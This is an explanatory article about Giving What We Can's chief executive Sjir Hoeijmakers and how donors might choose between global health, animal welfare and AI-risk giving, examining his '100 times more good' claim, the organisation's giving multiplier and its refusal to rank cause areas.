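# Sjir Hoeijmakers on how donors should choose between global health, animal welfare and AI risk

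## Hoeijmakers and the claim that donors can do 100 times more good

Sjir Hoeijmakers is the chief executive of Giving What We Can, an organisation that encourages people to give a fixed share of their income to the charities that do the most good. Anyone who tries this soon has to choose between very different problems, such as children dying of malaria, hens kept in cages, and the chance that an engineered pandemic or uncontrolled AI harms all of humanity. Hoeijmakers gives donors a lot of advice on how to choose, but he declines to tell them which problem to prioritise.

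Hoeijmakers grew up in the Netherlands and left college wanting to do good without knowing how. As he recalls in *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, a profile on the website of the effective altruism movement, he googled how to make the world a happier place and found a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. According to his Giving What We Can staff page, also titled *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, he helped Dutch municipalities set up experiments with elements of a basic income and crowdfunded his own pay. He then became a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to its members. His topics there included women's empowerment and whether donors should invest first and give later. He joined Giving What We Can as director of research in August 2022. The boards made him chief executive in November 2024, after he had served as acting and interim head that year, according to Kozak, Wilks and colleagues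 in *Announcing Sjir Hoeijmakers as the new CEO of Giving What We Can*.

### The pledge and its vocabulary

The organisation's main programme is the 10% Pledge. People who sign it promise to give at least a tenth of their income, until they retire, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others", according to Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give*. The pledge is not legally binding, and pledgers choose the charities themselves. By late August 2026, 11,207 people had signed, according to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*. The same page lists another 1,650 people with an active trial pledge, a smaller commitment that starts at 1% of income.

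It is unclear how many pledgers keep their promise. When the podcaster Spencer Greenberg pressed him in Clearer Thinking's *Can you do 100x more good?* (2025), Hoeijmakers estimated that 20 to 50% fully keep it, then widened the range to 20 to 80%. About 60% of pledgers record donations with Giving What We Can in their first year, and the share falls to about 30% over five years. The average pledger still gives roughly $100,000 over a lifetime, according to the organisation's *2025 Impact evaluation*, which also found that people drop out faster than it had thought.

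Until late 2014, pledgers promised to help people in developing countries. The pledge's current wording doesn't specify a cause area, meaning a broad problem that donations can address, such as global health or animal welfare. A donor's preferred cause area depends on their worldview, a set of values and beliefs about evidence that favours some kinds of giving over others. A donor who wants proof from randomised trials will choose differently from one willing to fund a project with a small chance of success. The preference also depends on the donor's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests they count, which may include distant people, animals and future generations.

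Cause neutrality means choosing causes by how much good a donation does, without favouring the ones a donor already feels attached to. A cause-neutral donor may still rank causes firmly.

### A claim about donors, not charities

Greenberg opened the interview by asking whether some charities do a hundred times more good than others. Hoeijmakers said he thought so, but argued instead that many people, perhaps most, could do more than a hundred times as much good as they do now, judged by their own values, if they reflected on those values and knew the evidence.

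The switch lets him avoid a problem Greenberg had pointed out. If the average donor achieves nothing, anyone can do infinitely better, so the ratio depends entirely on the baseline. Giving What We Can's *Our Research & Approach* gives a similar reason for talking about donors, which is that nobody can say exactly what an "average" charity is. Data on programmes alone would not support the claim either. *New Giving What We Can page on comparing charities* reports that in the best-known studies of global health, the top interventions were 30 to 50 times as cost-effective as the median one and 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. A charity that delivers an intervention may also have costs the studies leave out.

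Giving Multiplier's *Why effective giving?* cites experts who estimate that the most effective charities are about 100 times as effective as typical ones. Members of the public guess that the best charities are about 1.5 times as effective as the average, according to research described in Our World in Data's *Many of us can save a child's life*. The expert estimates are also judgements, but a gap that large helps explain why Hoeijmakers treats the problem as a lack of information more than a lack of generosity.

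He sometimes qualifies the claim. In the effective altruism profile, the hundredfold gain is available "in some cases", and he told Greenberg that the figure might be 10 for one person and 10,000 for another.

### Five principles

Hoeijmakers bases the claim on five principles. Giving What We Can sets them out in *Comparing charities*, where it says that each could plausibly multiply a donor's impact by ten.

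He starts with need. Rich countries already pay for basic healthcare, which is why Americans no longer die of malaria, while poor countries have far less money for it. The organisation compares the American poverty line of about $40 a day with the global line of $2.15, after adjusting for living costs. Doubling an income at the American line therefore takes at least ten times as much money. The argument assumes that doubling a very poor person's income matters as much as doubling a richer person's. Need can also guide the choice between animal charities. Farmed animals make up 99.6% of the animals that Americans kill, yet organisations working for them receive 0.8% of donations to animal charities, while shelters receive about 66%.

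His next principle is to rely on independent evidence. Shoppers find out whether a product works, but donors don't experience what they pay for, so charities with good marketing can grow whether or not they help anyone. Hoeijmakers nearly made this mistake himself. At Founders Pledge, he looked at Bandhan, an Indian organisation that lifted women out of extreme poverty for about $300 each, and wanted to drop it because its website looked like it was from the 1990s. His manager told him to look again, and Founders Pledge members eventually gave it more than $1 million. He recommends following an impact-focused evaluator such as GiveWell or Animal Charity Evaluators, which look for the most good done per dollar, and he thinks this is the easiest gain for most people.

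Cost-effectiveness measures how much good a programme does per dollar. A programme can have excellent evidence behind it and still cost too much for what it achieves. GiveWell uses cash transfers to very poor people as its benchmark and recommends only charities that it believes do at least ten times as much good per dollar. Hoeijmakers warns against taking cost-effectiveness too far, since some expensive, risky projects may be worth their cost in the long run.

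Leverage means using a small sum to influence how a larger one is spent. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project showed the government of Malawi that paint on sale there still contained lead, and persuaded it to enforce its existing ban. Lobbying often fails, so evaluators estimate the chance of success and multiply it by the size of the benefit. This gives the expected value, which is the average result of a choice with each outcome weighted by its probability. Hoeijmakers concedes that much of this depends on subjective judgement.

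Persuading other people to give is another form of leverage. Hoeijmakers told Greenberg that each dollar spent on Giving What We Can moves about six dollars to highly effective charities. In a later evaluation, the organisation estimated this giving multiplier at seven for 2025, based on $16 million in value at a cost of $2.3 million. The multiplier is a poor guide to the effect of an additional dollar because it is an average over past spending and relies partly on donors' own guesses about what they would have given anyway.

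The remaining principle is to consider a wider moral circle.

Two tenfold gains make a hundredfold gain only if they do not overlap. The organisation's clearest example combines need with cost-effectiveness. Moving a gift from poverty in the United States to cash transfers in a very poor country gives a factor of ten. Moving it again to a GiveWell recommendation gives a separate factor of ten, because GiveWell measures its charities against cash transfers. A donor who follows an evaluator and then claims a separate tenfold gain for cost-effectiveness counts much of the same improvement twice, so nobody should expect all five principles to yield a factor of 100,000. Hoeijmakers' own illustration in the interview is looser. He supposes a tenfold gain from helping children in poorer countries and a further five- or sevenfold gain from raising funds for malaria nets, which multiply to 50 or 70.

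### What the comparisons compare

One of his examples is the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which needs about $10,000 in donations for each wish it grants to a severely ill child. He says the same money could save two children from dying of malaria or another preventable disease, at about $5,000 a life.

The price holds up reasonably well. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in 2025 and expects the programmes it supported to save 86,000 lives, a crude average of just under $5,000 per life. But the price may rise. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced that the funder Coefficient Giving and its partner Good Ventures would put $2 billion into GiveWell's expanded malaria grantmaking alone. If that money pays for the cheapest work first, later donors will get less for their $5,000, although the funders also hope to create new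 opportunities for them.

The malaria gift is a hundred times better only if the donor values one life at fifty wishes or more, so that two lives are worth at least a hundred wishes. The prices alone don't establish this. I suspect that citing what most people would think is the wrong way to state a moral premise, and Hoeijmakers leaves the judgment to the donor.

In *How some charities save lives 100x more efficiently than others*, Hoeijmakers (2026) applied a stricter test by comparing charities with the same goal, GiveWell's top charities and St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in the United States. St. Jude puts the average cost of treating a child's cancer at $425,000, so saving a child there costs at least that much. GiveWell's charities save a life for $4,500, which makes the ratio about 94. The true ratio is probably higher, since some of the children die and many of the survivors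 had insurance and could have gone to another hospital.

He also checked whether research might change the result. To match GiveWell's charities, St. Jude would have to save about 600,000 children a year on its budget of about $2.8 billion, but cancer kills about 150,000 children a year worldwide. One reader objected that he had left out St. Jude's work with more than 400 hospitals around the world, but doubted that including it would overturn the result.

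A shelter spends about $3,000 to look after one cat or dog for a year. Hoeijmakers says campaigns to get chickens out of cages can give 30,000 chickens a much better year for the same sum, which is ten cents per chicken. Both gifts belong to animal welfare, but the donor still has to weigh a dog against a chicken. The hundredfold claim holds as long as one dog's year of care counts for no more than 300 chickens' better year, so it fails for a donor who gives chickens no weight.

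Comparing carbon offsets with climate policy work requires no such exchange rate, because both can be measured in tons of carbon cut. Offsets cost about $100 a ton if the buyer is lucky, while some policy work seems to have cost less than $1 a ton. The policy figure is the more doubtful one because it depends on estimates of how much a campaign changed what a government did.

The St. Jude, shelter and offset comparisons each stay inside one cause area, and the wish comparison at least stays with sick children. Need, evidence, cost and leverage can make one charity better than another without requiring a donor to care about anyone new. A donor needs a wider moral circle to move from malaria to farmed animals, or to people not yet born. Hoeijmakers gave Greenberg no figure for comparing the good a donation does across those groups, and no estimate of what it costs to reduce the risk of an AI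 catastrophe. In the St. Jude article he writes that comparing charities with different goals takes ethical assumptions "that many people will disagree on".

### How far the moral circle should reach

Hoeijmakers told Greenberg that his own views "go quite far" and that he includes many beings in his moral circle because of the evidence that they can suffer. He said that Giving What We Can values impartiality but takes no strong position on how far a donor's concern should extend.

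Conversations have convinced Hoeijmakers that he should talk about impartiality more. In the October 2025 How I Learned to Love Shrimp episode *Sjir Hoeijmakers on a small commitment that will help millions of animals*, he said he had long taken the idea for granted because it felt so natural to him. When he asks people, they agree that a child's birthplace should not matter, and even that chickens may experience the world somewhat as dogs do, but they often give as if they believed otherwise. He credits Singer's thought experiment with making this inconsistency hard to ignore. In it, someone who would ruin an expensive suit to pull a drowning girl from a pond could save a child abroad for a similar amount.

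This makes the phrase "by their own values" somewhat harder to justify. A cheaper way to save a child serves a goal the donor already has, but deciding that chickens count changes the goal. The enormous gain that follows is a gain by the donor's own values only if they really held that view all along or come to hold it on reflection. Hoeijmakers' evidence that many people would is mostly his experience of talking to them. If a donor thinks it over and still counts only humans, helping the 30,000 chickens does no good by that donor's values.

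### Three buckets

Hoeijmakers divides spending into three buckets: one for oneself and the people close by, one for causes one is passionate about, and one for charities chosen for their impact. He thinks most people do not know that the impact bucket exists, and he wants them to put something in it. He does not want them to stop giving to Make-A-Wish. The money could come from what they spend on restaurant meals or holidays.

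Greenberg asked why people shouldn't move all their charitable giving into the impact bucket if it does so much more good. Hoeijmakers called this a fair challenge and said that everyone has to settle it personally. He thinks the world gains most from getting people to start using the impact bucket at all, and much less from pushing those who are already generous to give up what remains.

That is a sensible answer about persuasion, but it doesn't settle the question of principle. His comments on his own giving go further. When a friend runs a charity race, he may chip in because it feels good and he wants to support the friend, reasons he describes as partly selfish or social. He does not claim that the race is the best use of the money. On this view, a gift from the passion bucket serves friendship or loyalty, and the hundredfold comparison applies only to the part of a person's values that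 aims at the good of everyone.

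## Where Hoeijmakers gives his own money

Hoeijmakers gives away about half of his income. He worked up to that share slowly, with a 5% trial pledge in 2018, the 10% Pledge in 2019 and later a pledge of 20%. On How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he said he can afford it because he earns a good salary and has tried to base his spending on his needs instead of his income. He has kept a spreadsheet of his expenses since 2016 and treats his giving as something of a game, with the aim of becoming a "giving millionaire". On Clearer Thinking, he said that half would be far too much to ask of others because most people could not go on living as they do.

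Hoeijmakers does much of his giving through salary sacrifice, which means he takes a lower salary than Giving What We Can would otherwise pay him and counts the difference as a donation. He advises most people against doing this. He says it would be quite a coincidence if the charity you work for were also the one where your money does the most good, since some excellent organisations need staff more than cash. He makes an exception for himself because he thinks the evidence for his employer is strong. It is also less of a coincidence in his case, since he says he does this work because getting others to give has so much leverage.

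The rest of his money goes to a wide range of organisations. Giving What We Can (2025) published a list of what several staff members gave that year and why. Hoeijmakers named ten recipients but no amounts.

| Recipients in 2025 | His reason |
|---|---|
| Giving What We Can's Global Health and Wellbeing Fund, Effective Animal Advocacy Fund, and Risks and Resilience Fund | He recommends these to most people who have no expertise in evaluating charities, and he wants to follow his own advice |
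| Happier Lives Institute, Animal Charity Evaluators, Ambitious Impact | They build infrastructure for more high-impact giving and can use more money |
| High Impact Professionals, Giving What We Can | They multiply his donations quite reliably |
| Effective Altruism Netherlands, Patient Philanthropy Fund | He co-founded both and knows that they could use more money |

The Happier Lives Institute looks for charities that do the most for people's wellbeing, and Ambitious Impact trains people to start new charities. In earlier years Hoeijmakers also donated to some of those new charities, to Animal Advocacy Careers, and to Doneer Effectief, which promotes effective giving in the Netherlands. He gave the same reason for donating to all three Giving What We Can funds, so his donation to the Risks and Resilience Fund is not evidence of how he ranks AI risk against malaria.

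Hoeijmakers generally prefers to give through funds, in which expert grantmakers distribute pooled donations. The grantmakers can send money to whatever is most urgent at the time, while a charity recommendation may rest on outdated evidence. He knows of no such fund for organisations that promote giving, so he picks those himself, which he admits takes some inside knowledge.

### Why he spreads his gifts

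He told the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp that he does not know which cause area has the highest impact. Giving to several also makes him read about all of them and lets him speak for different causes when he talks to other donors. Every year he and his friends hold a pledge party where they decide on their donations and challenge each other's choices. He fears that giving everything to his own organisation would give him tunnel vision.

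Not knowing which area is best isn't enough reason on its own to split donations. Suppose a donor has $1,000 and wants to do as much good as possible on average. A dollar to global health does 4 units of good for certain. A dollar to animal welfare does 10 units if chickens suffer as much as the donor fears and none if they don't. The donor thinks these are equally likely, so a dollar to animal welfare does 5 units on average. Giving everything to animal welfare does 5,000 units of good on average, and an even split does 4,500. The 5 units already account for the donor's doubt about chickens, so that doubt isn't a further reason to give less to animal welfare.

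The same holds for any number of options. If each dollar to option *i* does an expected *m*ᵢ units of good and the donor gives it *x*ᵢ dollars, the total is the sum of *m*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. As long as the gifts are too small to change any *m*ᵢ, the total is highest when all the money goes to the option with the largest *m*ᵢ. A reader raised a practical version of this objection under Giving What We Can's 2024 post on staff donations. The reader accepted that giving to several organisations may appeal more to new donors, but thought staff should be open about why they split their gifts, even if splitting lowers their direct impact.

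Splitting does make the result less risky. In the example, the even split does either 2,000 or 7,000 units of good, while the gift to animals does 10,000 or nothing. In Giving What We Can's list, Hoeijmakers' colleague James Rayton describes spreading his gifts as "de-risking my impact". He puts 40% into a GiveWell fund and 10% into each of six other places. But investors hedge because a total loss would ruin them, whereas a donor is no poorer if a gift achieves nothing. The children and chickens don't benefit from one donor's steadier record, and thousands of other donors already spread money across causes.

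How much good a donor loses by splitting depends on how much the options differ in good done per dollar. In the example, the loss is 10%. If a donor thought that one of three areas did ten times as much good per dollar as each of the others, splitting equally among them would lose 60% of the possible good. Hoeijmakers has given no such estimates for cause areas, so nobody can work out how much good he loses by splitting his own donations.

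### When splitting makes sense

Even a donor who only wants to do the most good should split a gift that is large enough to run into diminishing returns. Charities tend to fund their best projects first, so each additional dollar does a little less good, until another charity becomes the better choice. One person's donations are rarely large enough for that to happen. GiveWell directs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few thousand more or less will not change how much good the next malaria net does, though the same amount might change what the next dollar achieves at a newly founded charity.

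Diminishing returns matter more for someone whose example others follow. Hoeijmakers says pledgers give about $50 million a year. If they all gave to the chief executive's favourite charity, it would soon run out of good ways to spend the money.

Doubt about values may also work differently from doubt about facts. The example put chickens and children on one scale, but a donor who can find no such scale cannot calculate an expected value across worldviews. Some philosophers would give each moral view a share of the budget in proportion to how plausible the donor finds it, or would imagine a parliament where delegates for each view bargain over the budget. Donors who use either method will often split their giving. Those who follow only the view they find most plausible, or who do find a common scale, will usually give to one cause. In the interviews, Hoeijmakers does not say which approach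 he takes, or whether his doubt is mainly about facts or about values.

His wish to keep reading and to speak for several causes is a better defence of splitting, because the calculation leaves out these benefits. If giving to animal charities helps him persuade even one person to start supporting them, that person's donations could make up for some or all of what he loses by splitting. He also thinks donors can be more convincing than employees, since listeners may suspect that someone who works for a cause is advocating for their own job. Small gifts would probably be enough to get these benefits, though. A donor could put 90% into the best option, divide the rest, and still have a reason to read about every cause. Most donors also have less to gain from splitting than he does, because they do not spend their working lives advising people with very different values.

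### His best guess: getting others to give

Hoeijmakers is uncertain about causes, but his best guess is that the most impact lies in what he calls multiplier charities, which raise money for other charities. His confidence comes partly from experience. Two friends took a pledge after talking with him, though he had not been trying to persuade them. He then asked for a 30-minute talk about effective giving as his only birthday present, and quite a few of the people who agreed later pledged. He is sure that the people he has inspired do more good with their money than he does with his.

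He held a milder version of this view before he ran the organisation. In *Four claims about the role of effective giving in the EA community*, Hoeijmakers (2023) argued that most people in the effective altruism movement should give at least a tenth of their income, but that nobody should have to. He wrote that giving that much should be enough to belong to the movement, whatever one's job, and that people should also be able to give effectively without joining it. He thought many members believed that changing career nearly always did more good than donating, but he considered this an open question, partly because not everyone can switch to a high-impact job. The most recent figures he could find were from a 2020 survey, in which only 20% of respondents gave a tenth or more.

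Few readers disagreed in principle, although one doubted that a typical American in their twenties could afford to give 10%. In the post, Hoeijmakers counted the chance to persuade others as another reason to give. By 2025, his best guess for where to give had become organisations that do this persuading.

### How the multiplier works

The figure of six that he cites comes from *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025). Whitfield, who works for the organisation, estimates how much money it caused people to give to highly effective charities, subtracts what its staff could have contributed in other jobs, and divides the result by what the organisation spent.

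Most of the value comes from pledgers. Whitfield starts with the donations they record and adds 14% for gifts they didn't record. About 77% of that money goes to charities that count as highly effective. Giving What We Can takes credit for about 33% of this amount, the share it believes donors would not have given otherwise, so $100 in recorded donations counts as about $29. Whitfield averages the total for 2023 and 2024 with a projection of what new pledgers will give over their lifetimes, and estimates the value at $20 million.

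The 33% is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from surveys that ask donors what they would have given if Giving What We Can did not exist, which is hard for them to know, and they may credit the organisation too much out of politeness. Whitfield assumes that it had half as much influence on people who didn't reply, and admits having no strong reason for choosing half. The figure is lower for larger donors, at 14% for major pledgers compared with 37% for ordinary ones. Whitfield leaves out pledgers who average more than $1 million a year because the survey found no sign that the organisation influenced them.

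The multiplier falls to 0.9 if every assumption is set to its pessimistic value. Whitfield thinks it very unlikely that all of them are wrong in the same direction. But Giving What We Can's *Understanding and improving our impact is core to our work* acknowledges that if the multiplier is below one, the organisation could do more good by passing its funding straight to charities. The estimate for 2020 to 2022 was 30. It fell to six mainly because costs rose and fewer people pledged, and partly because Whitfield used stricter methods. I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between six and seven when the number can drop by 80% from one evaluation to the next.

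Outside estimates are higher. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* reworks the same evaluation and gets between 8.3 and 9.2. The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH) put the effect of an additional dollar in 2025 at about 13, with high uncertainty. Whitfield, however, expects an additional dollar to do less than the average one. Hoeijmakers says that, because of the organisation's impact evaluation, he knows "almost for a fact" that it will spend the extra money from his salary really well. That is too confident, since the evaluation measures the effect of the average dollar and his money would be additional.

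He is more candid about his doubts that pledgers keep their promise. On Clearer Thinking, he said that few people replied when staff followed up with pledgers who had not recorded donations, and that perhaps none of those who replied had fulfilled the pledge. Whitfield calculates the multiplier from recorded donations, not promises, so unfulfilled pledges weaken it less than it might seem. They matter most for the projection of future giving. Giving What We Can found faster dropout in its evaluation for 2025, but this barely changed its estimate of what a pledge is worth. It also found that pledgers who stay give more over time.

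Hoeijmakers also has a stake in the result, because he runs the organisation, his staff calculate the multiplier, and donors use it to decide whether to fund the organisation. His decision to give up salary suggests that he believes the number, but it doesn't make the number more accurate.

### Who chooses the cause

The multiplier counts a dollar for malaria nets the same as a dollar for campaigns against cages, so a donor who values only one cause needs to know how much of the money goes to it. Suppose this donor gives $1,000 to Giving What We Can, which moves $6,000 to charities as a result. That does more for the chosen cause than giving the $1,000 directly if more than a sixth of the $6,000 goes to that cause, assuming the charities are as good as the one the donor would have picked. The threshold is one divided by the multiplier, so it rises to a third if the true multiplier is three.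 At 0.9, no share is large enough.

A donor who cares only about global health probably still gains by funding Giving What We Can. According to *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, 45% of pledge donations in 2023 and 2024 went to global health and wellbeing, nearly all of it to high-impact work. That is about half of the pledge money that counts towards the multiplier, so each dollar given to Giving What We Can would move roughly three dollars to global health. A reader commenting under the organisation's 2025 list asked Rayton and another colleague who gave mostly to global health whether they had considered funding their employer or taking less pay instead.

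The figures look worse for a donor who cares only about animals. Hoeijmakers told How I Learned to Love Shrimp that animal programmes received $6 million through the organisation's platform in 2024, and Giving What We Can's *What we achieved together* (2025) put all donations that year at $80 million. That is 7.5%, and at that share a dollar would move only 45 cents to animals. The real share may be higher, because the $6 million leaves out gifts that people made to animal charities elsewhere, but it would have to more than double, to a sixth, for a dollar to move a dollar to animals.

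A gift to Giving What We Can lets other donors choose the cause. This suits Hoeijmakers, who doesn't know which area is best, and it spreads his money across areas without his having to split it. A donor convinced that farmed animals come first would do better to look for an organisation that raises money only for them.

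## A donor with $5,000: three causes and no ranking

A donor with $5,000 and no favourite cause can start with Giving What We Can's page *How do I choose among these charities and funds?* The organisation recommends funds to most donors, but they still have to choose a cause area first. The page describes what $5,000 could do in each.

### What the money buys

In global health, $5,000 saves about one child's life, at the price Hoeijmakers gave on Clearer Thinking.

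In animal welfare, $5,000 spent on campaigns to make companies go cage-free improves the lives of at least 50,000 chickens. Giving What We Can takes this figure from Founders Pledge, which estimated from data for 2016, 2018 and 2019 that each dollar significantly improved conditions for 10 to 160 chickens. Giving What We Can uses the low end because the estimates are old and the early campaigns were unusually cheap. Even the low end may be too high. In November 2023, Hoeijmakers wrote that his team expected current campaigns by The Humane League, a charity that lobbies food companies, to be much less cost-effective than those of 2016 and 2017.

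A $5,000 donation to reduce global catastrophic risks pays for about a week of research into a problem such as nuclear security, biosecurity or AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The researcher might make a breakthrough or find nothing useful. To compare that week of work with results such as a saved child or an uncaged hen, a donor would need an estimate of how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe, and Giving What We Can doesn't offer one here.

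The organisation then tells donors to consider how comfortable they are with uncertainty, how much weight they give the number of lives affected, how they value humans compared with other animals, and whether they care more about suffering now or in the future. It calls all four value judgements, but the first is partly about facts. A donor who avoids speculative research may do so because they believe it achieves less than its supporters hope.

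### The child and the chickens

How a donor compares humans with animals can determine which cause they choose, as an illustrative calculation shows. Neither Hoeijmakers nor Giving What We Can has published this calculation.

Hoeijmakers' figures imply that a dollar improves about ten chicken-years, where one chicken-year is a year of one hen's life. So $5,000 improves 50,000 of them. Suppose that saving a child's life is worth 50 years of healthy human life, and let *w* be the value of one improved chicken-year, also measured in healthy human years. The gift to animals does more good if

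50,000 × *w* > 50,

which means that *w* has to be greater than one thousandth.

The number *w* is the value of the improvement alone, not of the hen's whole life. Suppose a donor thinks that a good year for a hen matters a hundredth as much as a good year for a person, and that leaving the cage gives a hen a tenth of the value of a good year. This donor's *w* is one thousandth, so the two gifts do equal good. If the donor doubles either guess, the gift for hens does more good.

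Better evidence would move the threshold. If campaigns now achieve only a fifth of what Hoeijmakers says, *w* has to exceed 1 in 200. If they achieve 160 chicken-years per dollar, it only has to exceed 1 in 16,000. But donors' values for *w* differ by much more than these thresholds do, and for donors who put it at zero, no evidence about campaigns could make the chickens the better choice.

### The All Causes bundle

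Many people have told Giving What We Can that they gave nothing at first because they found the decision so hard. For donors who are stuck, it offers the All Causes bundle, which splits a donation among the cause areas, equally or in proportions the donor picks. *GWWC's new recommendations and cause area funds* (Hoeijmakers, Townsend and Alana HF, 2023) announced the organisation's own funds for each area.

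An equal split of $5,000 puts about $1,667 into each area. At the prices above, the global health share covers a third of the cost of saving a child, the animal welfare share pays for better conditions for nearly 17,000 chickens, and the AI risk share pays for about two days of research.

The bundle protects donors against a very bad guess. As long as every area does some good and the gift is too small to run into diminishing returns, an equal split does at least a third as much good as the best single choice. Picking one area can turn out far worse. A donor who gives everything to global health and later decides that *w* is a tenth will conclude that helping chickens would have done a hundred times as much good. But if a donor already leans strongly towards one cause, choosing the bundle can mean giving up as much as two thirds of the good they could have done.

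### What staff say when donors ask for a ranking

Michael Townsend, then a researcher at Giving What We Can, gave the fullest defence of the refusal to rank. The organisation's research team took questions on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, on 27 and 28 November 2023. A reader, Vasco Grilo, asked what the team would tell someone with $1 million who had no commitment to any cause and wanted to defer completely to the team.

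Townsend said they would probably suggest the bundle, split equally. He admitted that this was not the best way to handle moral uncertainty, because different worldviews could "trade". Suppose a donor splits $5,000 equally between two projects, each the best by one worldview's standards and worthless by the other's. By either standard, the donor achieves 50% of what the full $5,000 could have achieved. If a third project is 70% as good as the best one by both standards, giving it the full $5,000 achieves 70% by each. Townsend said nobody on the team had prioritised working out such a portfolio.

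Grilo also asked whether the team was confident that the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities, was less than ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's Top Charities Fund. Townsend said the team was not confident, because the answer depended on how one values animals and the team did not know exactly how cost-effective the animal fund was.

Townsend was asked whether the team would still recommend GiveWell's fund if it thought the animal fund was more than ten times better. He replied that they would drop GiveWell's fund only if no sufficiently plausible worldview made it the best option they knew of. He gave the same answer about the "meat-eater problem", the worry that people whose lives donors save will go on to eat animals, so saving them might reduce overall welfare. The team had not considered this problem when it evaluated GiveWell.

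These answers are all based on the same test. Giving What We Can tries to find the best option within each plausible worldview. Townsend explained that such a worldview has to focus on outcomes, be somewhat impartial, and rely on evidence and reason. Global health suits donors who put people before animals, distrust highly theoretical plans, and place great value on saving lives or raising incomes, though they don't need to hold all of these beliefs.

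Grilo's questions raise the problem of who decides what counts as plausible. Townsend conceded that the team had no strong justification. He called the decision a subjective judgement, informed by other organisations' work on which cause areas deserve money first. Only two people were working directly on the recommendations, and they did not want to impose their own views on contested questions. Townsend said he personally would probably give everything to the Risks and Resilience Fund.

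Hoeijmakers has said less about the test. On the podcast How I Learned to Love Shrimp, he described a plausible worldview as some set of values and said that choosing one involved a lot of subjectivity. He added that the team tries to argue for its choices openly in its reports.

Grilo raised the issue again in EA Forum's *Ask Me Anything*, a week of questions that Grace Adams of Giving What We Can opened on 16 December 2024. Adams quoted the organisation's published position that there are compelling reasons to support any of the recommended areas and that the best one depends heavily on values. She said a ranked list was unlikely unless the organisation changed how it thinks about worldviews.

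Grilo was not satisfied with the published explanation either. Giving What We Can says that no area comes first on all three of scale, neglectedness and tractability. It describes catastrophic risk as the largest problem and global health as the easiest to make progress on, with animal welfare in between on both. Grilo pointed out that cost-effectiveness is the product of the three factors, as people usually define them. An area that scores 5 on each gets 125, while one that scores 10, 2 and 2 gets only 40, even though it leads on one factor. So the areas may not be close in cost-effectiveness even if none leads on all three. Adams said the organisation had no plans to analyse this but that she would like to see its thinking develop.

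Another reader defended the organisation on grounds of cause neutrality, arguing that the pledge should commit people to a method for doing good rather than to the method's current answer. Grilo replied that a cause-neutral organisation should recommend whatever comes out best under its method, which he thought was animal welfare. Ranking the causes would not tie the pledge to the current answer, since Giving What We Can could change the order next year without altering the pledge.

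### The gain that donors may be missing

Giving What We Can's own publications suggest that donors may do less good because it refuses to rank causes. In its account of its research, the organisation writes that the choice of cause may matter even more than the choice of charity, and cites an estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that choosing the right problem could lead to up to 1,000 times more impact. Alana HF, writing for the organisation in *New Giving What We Can page on comparing charities* in December 2024, was more careful, saying that the gaps between cause areas may be larger than the gaps within them, depending on the donor's values. If so, the organisation helps donors choose between charities within a cause but leaves them to make the more important choice, between causes, on their own.

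The best reply is that either option could be much better, depending on *w*. Helping the chickens does ten times as much good as helping the child for a donor who sets *w* at a hundredth, but a tenth as much for one who sets it at one ten-thousandth. If both donors followed a single official ranking, one of them would choose the option that does a tenth as much good by their own values.

That is a good reason not to choose *w* for donors, but a weaker reason not to tell them where the threshold lies. Giving What We Can could publish the equation with its best estimates and uncertainty ranges, so that donors can see which gift their values favour. In the exchange with Grilo, the reader who defended cause neutrality mentioned that the research group Rethink Priorities already has tools that give different answers under different assumptions. A ranking that depends on the donor's values would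 be a better fit for Hoeijmakers' claim about doing more good "by their own values" than a list of four things to think about.

### A shortlist is already a ranking

Giving What We Can does rank causes when it decides which ones to recommend. It explains in *How we choose which charities to recommend* that its work starts by asking which global problems are most pressing and solvable, which it calls cause prioritization. Opera, for example, is not among the areas it recommends.

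But a shortlist needs much less precision than a full ranking. A teacher can know which three essays are the best in the class without knowing which should win. The organisation also says a good programme may be missing from the list only because nobody has evaluated it yet.

But the shortlist still depends on moral judgements. The impartiality condition excludes a worldview that counts only the donor's compatriots but allows one that puts humans before animals, although many supporters of animal charities would call that a bias too. Staff have already decided that some moral views are too implausible to serve. They could also judge how plausible the remaining ones are, but they choose not to.

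### Which comes first, impact or values?

The FAQ tells donors to begin with the cause that fits their values. Giving What We Can's *Choosing a cause to support* seems to contradict this. It tells donors to choose mainly on impact, judged by scale, tractability and need for funding, and to use personal values to decide between causes with roughly equal expected impact.

The two pages are easier to reconcile if "values" means something different in each. The FAQ is about moral weights such as *w*, which a donor needs in order to estimate the impact of helping chickens. In the guide, "values" seems to mean personal attachments. The guide suggests setting aside a small part of the budget for causes the donor feels passionate about, much like Hoeijmakers' passion bucket.

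Even on this reading, the guide is hard to apply. Its examples compare a rare disease with a common one, or a mild illness with a severe one, so the same kind of being benefits each time. A donor choosing between preventing malaria and getting chickens out of cages cannot tell whether the expected impacts are "roughly equal" without choosing a value for *w*. The organisation should say this in the guide, because a new donor could easily conclude that scale alone favours the chickens.

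### Are these the right worldviews?

In *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking*, the philosopher Richard Chappell questions how funders define worldviews and criticises how Open Philanthropy, the large funder now called Coefficient Giving, divides its money. He was not writing about Giving What We Can, but Townsend described his team's approach as very similar to Open Philanthropy's, so much of the criticism applies to it too.

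Chappell describes Open Philanthropy as working with three worldviews. Two focus on the near term, one counting humans and animals and the other only humans. The third is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Chappell thinks the human-only view has weak foundations, since he sees little reason to ignore suffering just because the sufferer belongs to another species.

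He would still fund global health, but for a different reason. Healthy people work, raise families and help their societies develop, so saving lives reliably increases what humanity can do. He therefore proposes dividing the money between reducing suffering, reliably increasing human capacity, and long shots with enormous potential benefits. A donor would then ask how far to trust speculative estimates and how much good a saved life leads to later. If the child's survival in the $5,000 example also brought other people benefits worth 50 healthy years, the gift to global health would be worth 100 healthy years in total. Helping chickens would then do more good only if *w* exceeded 1 in 500.

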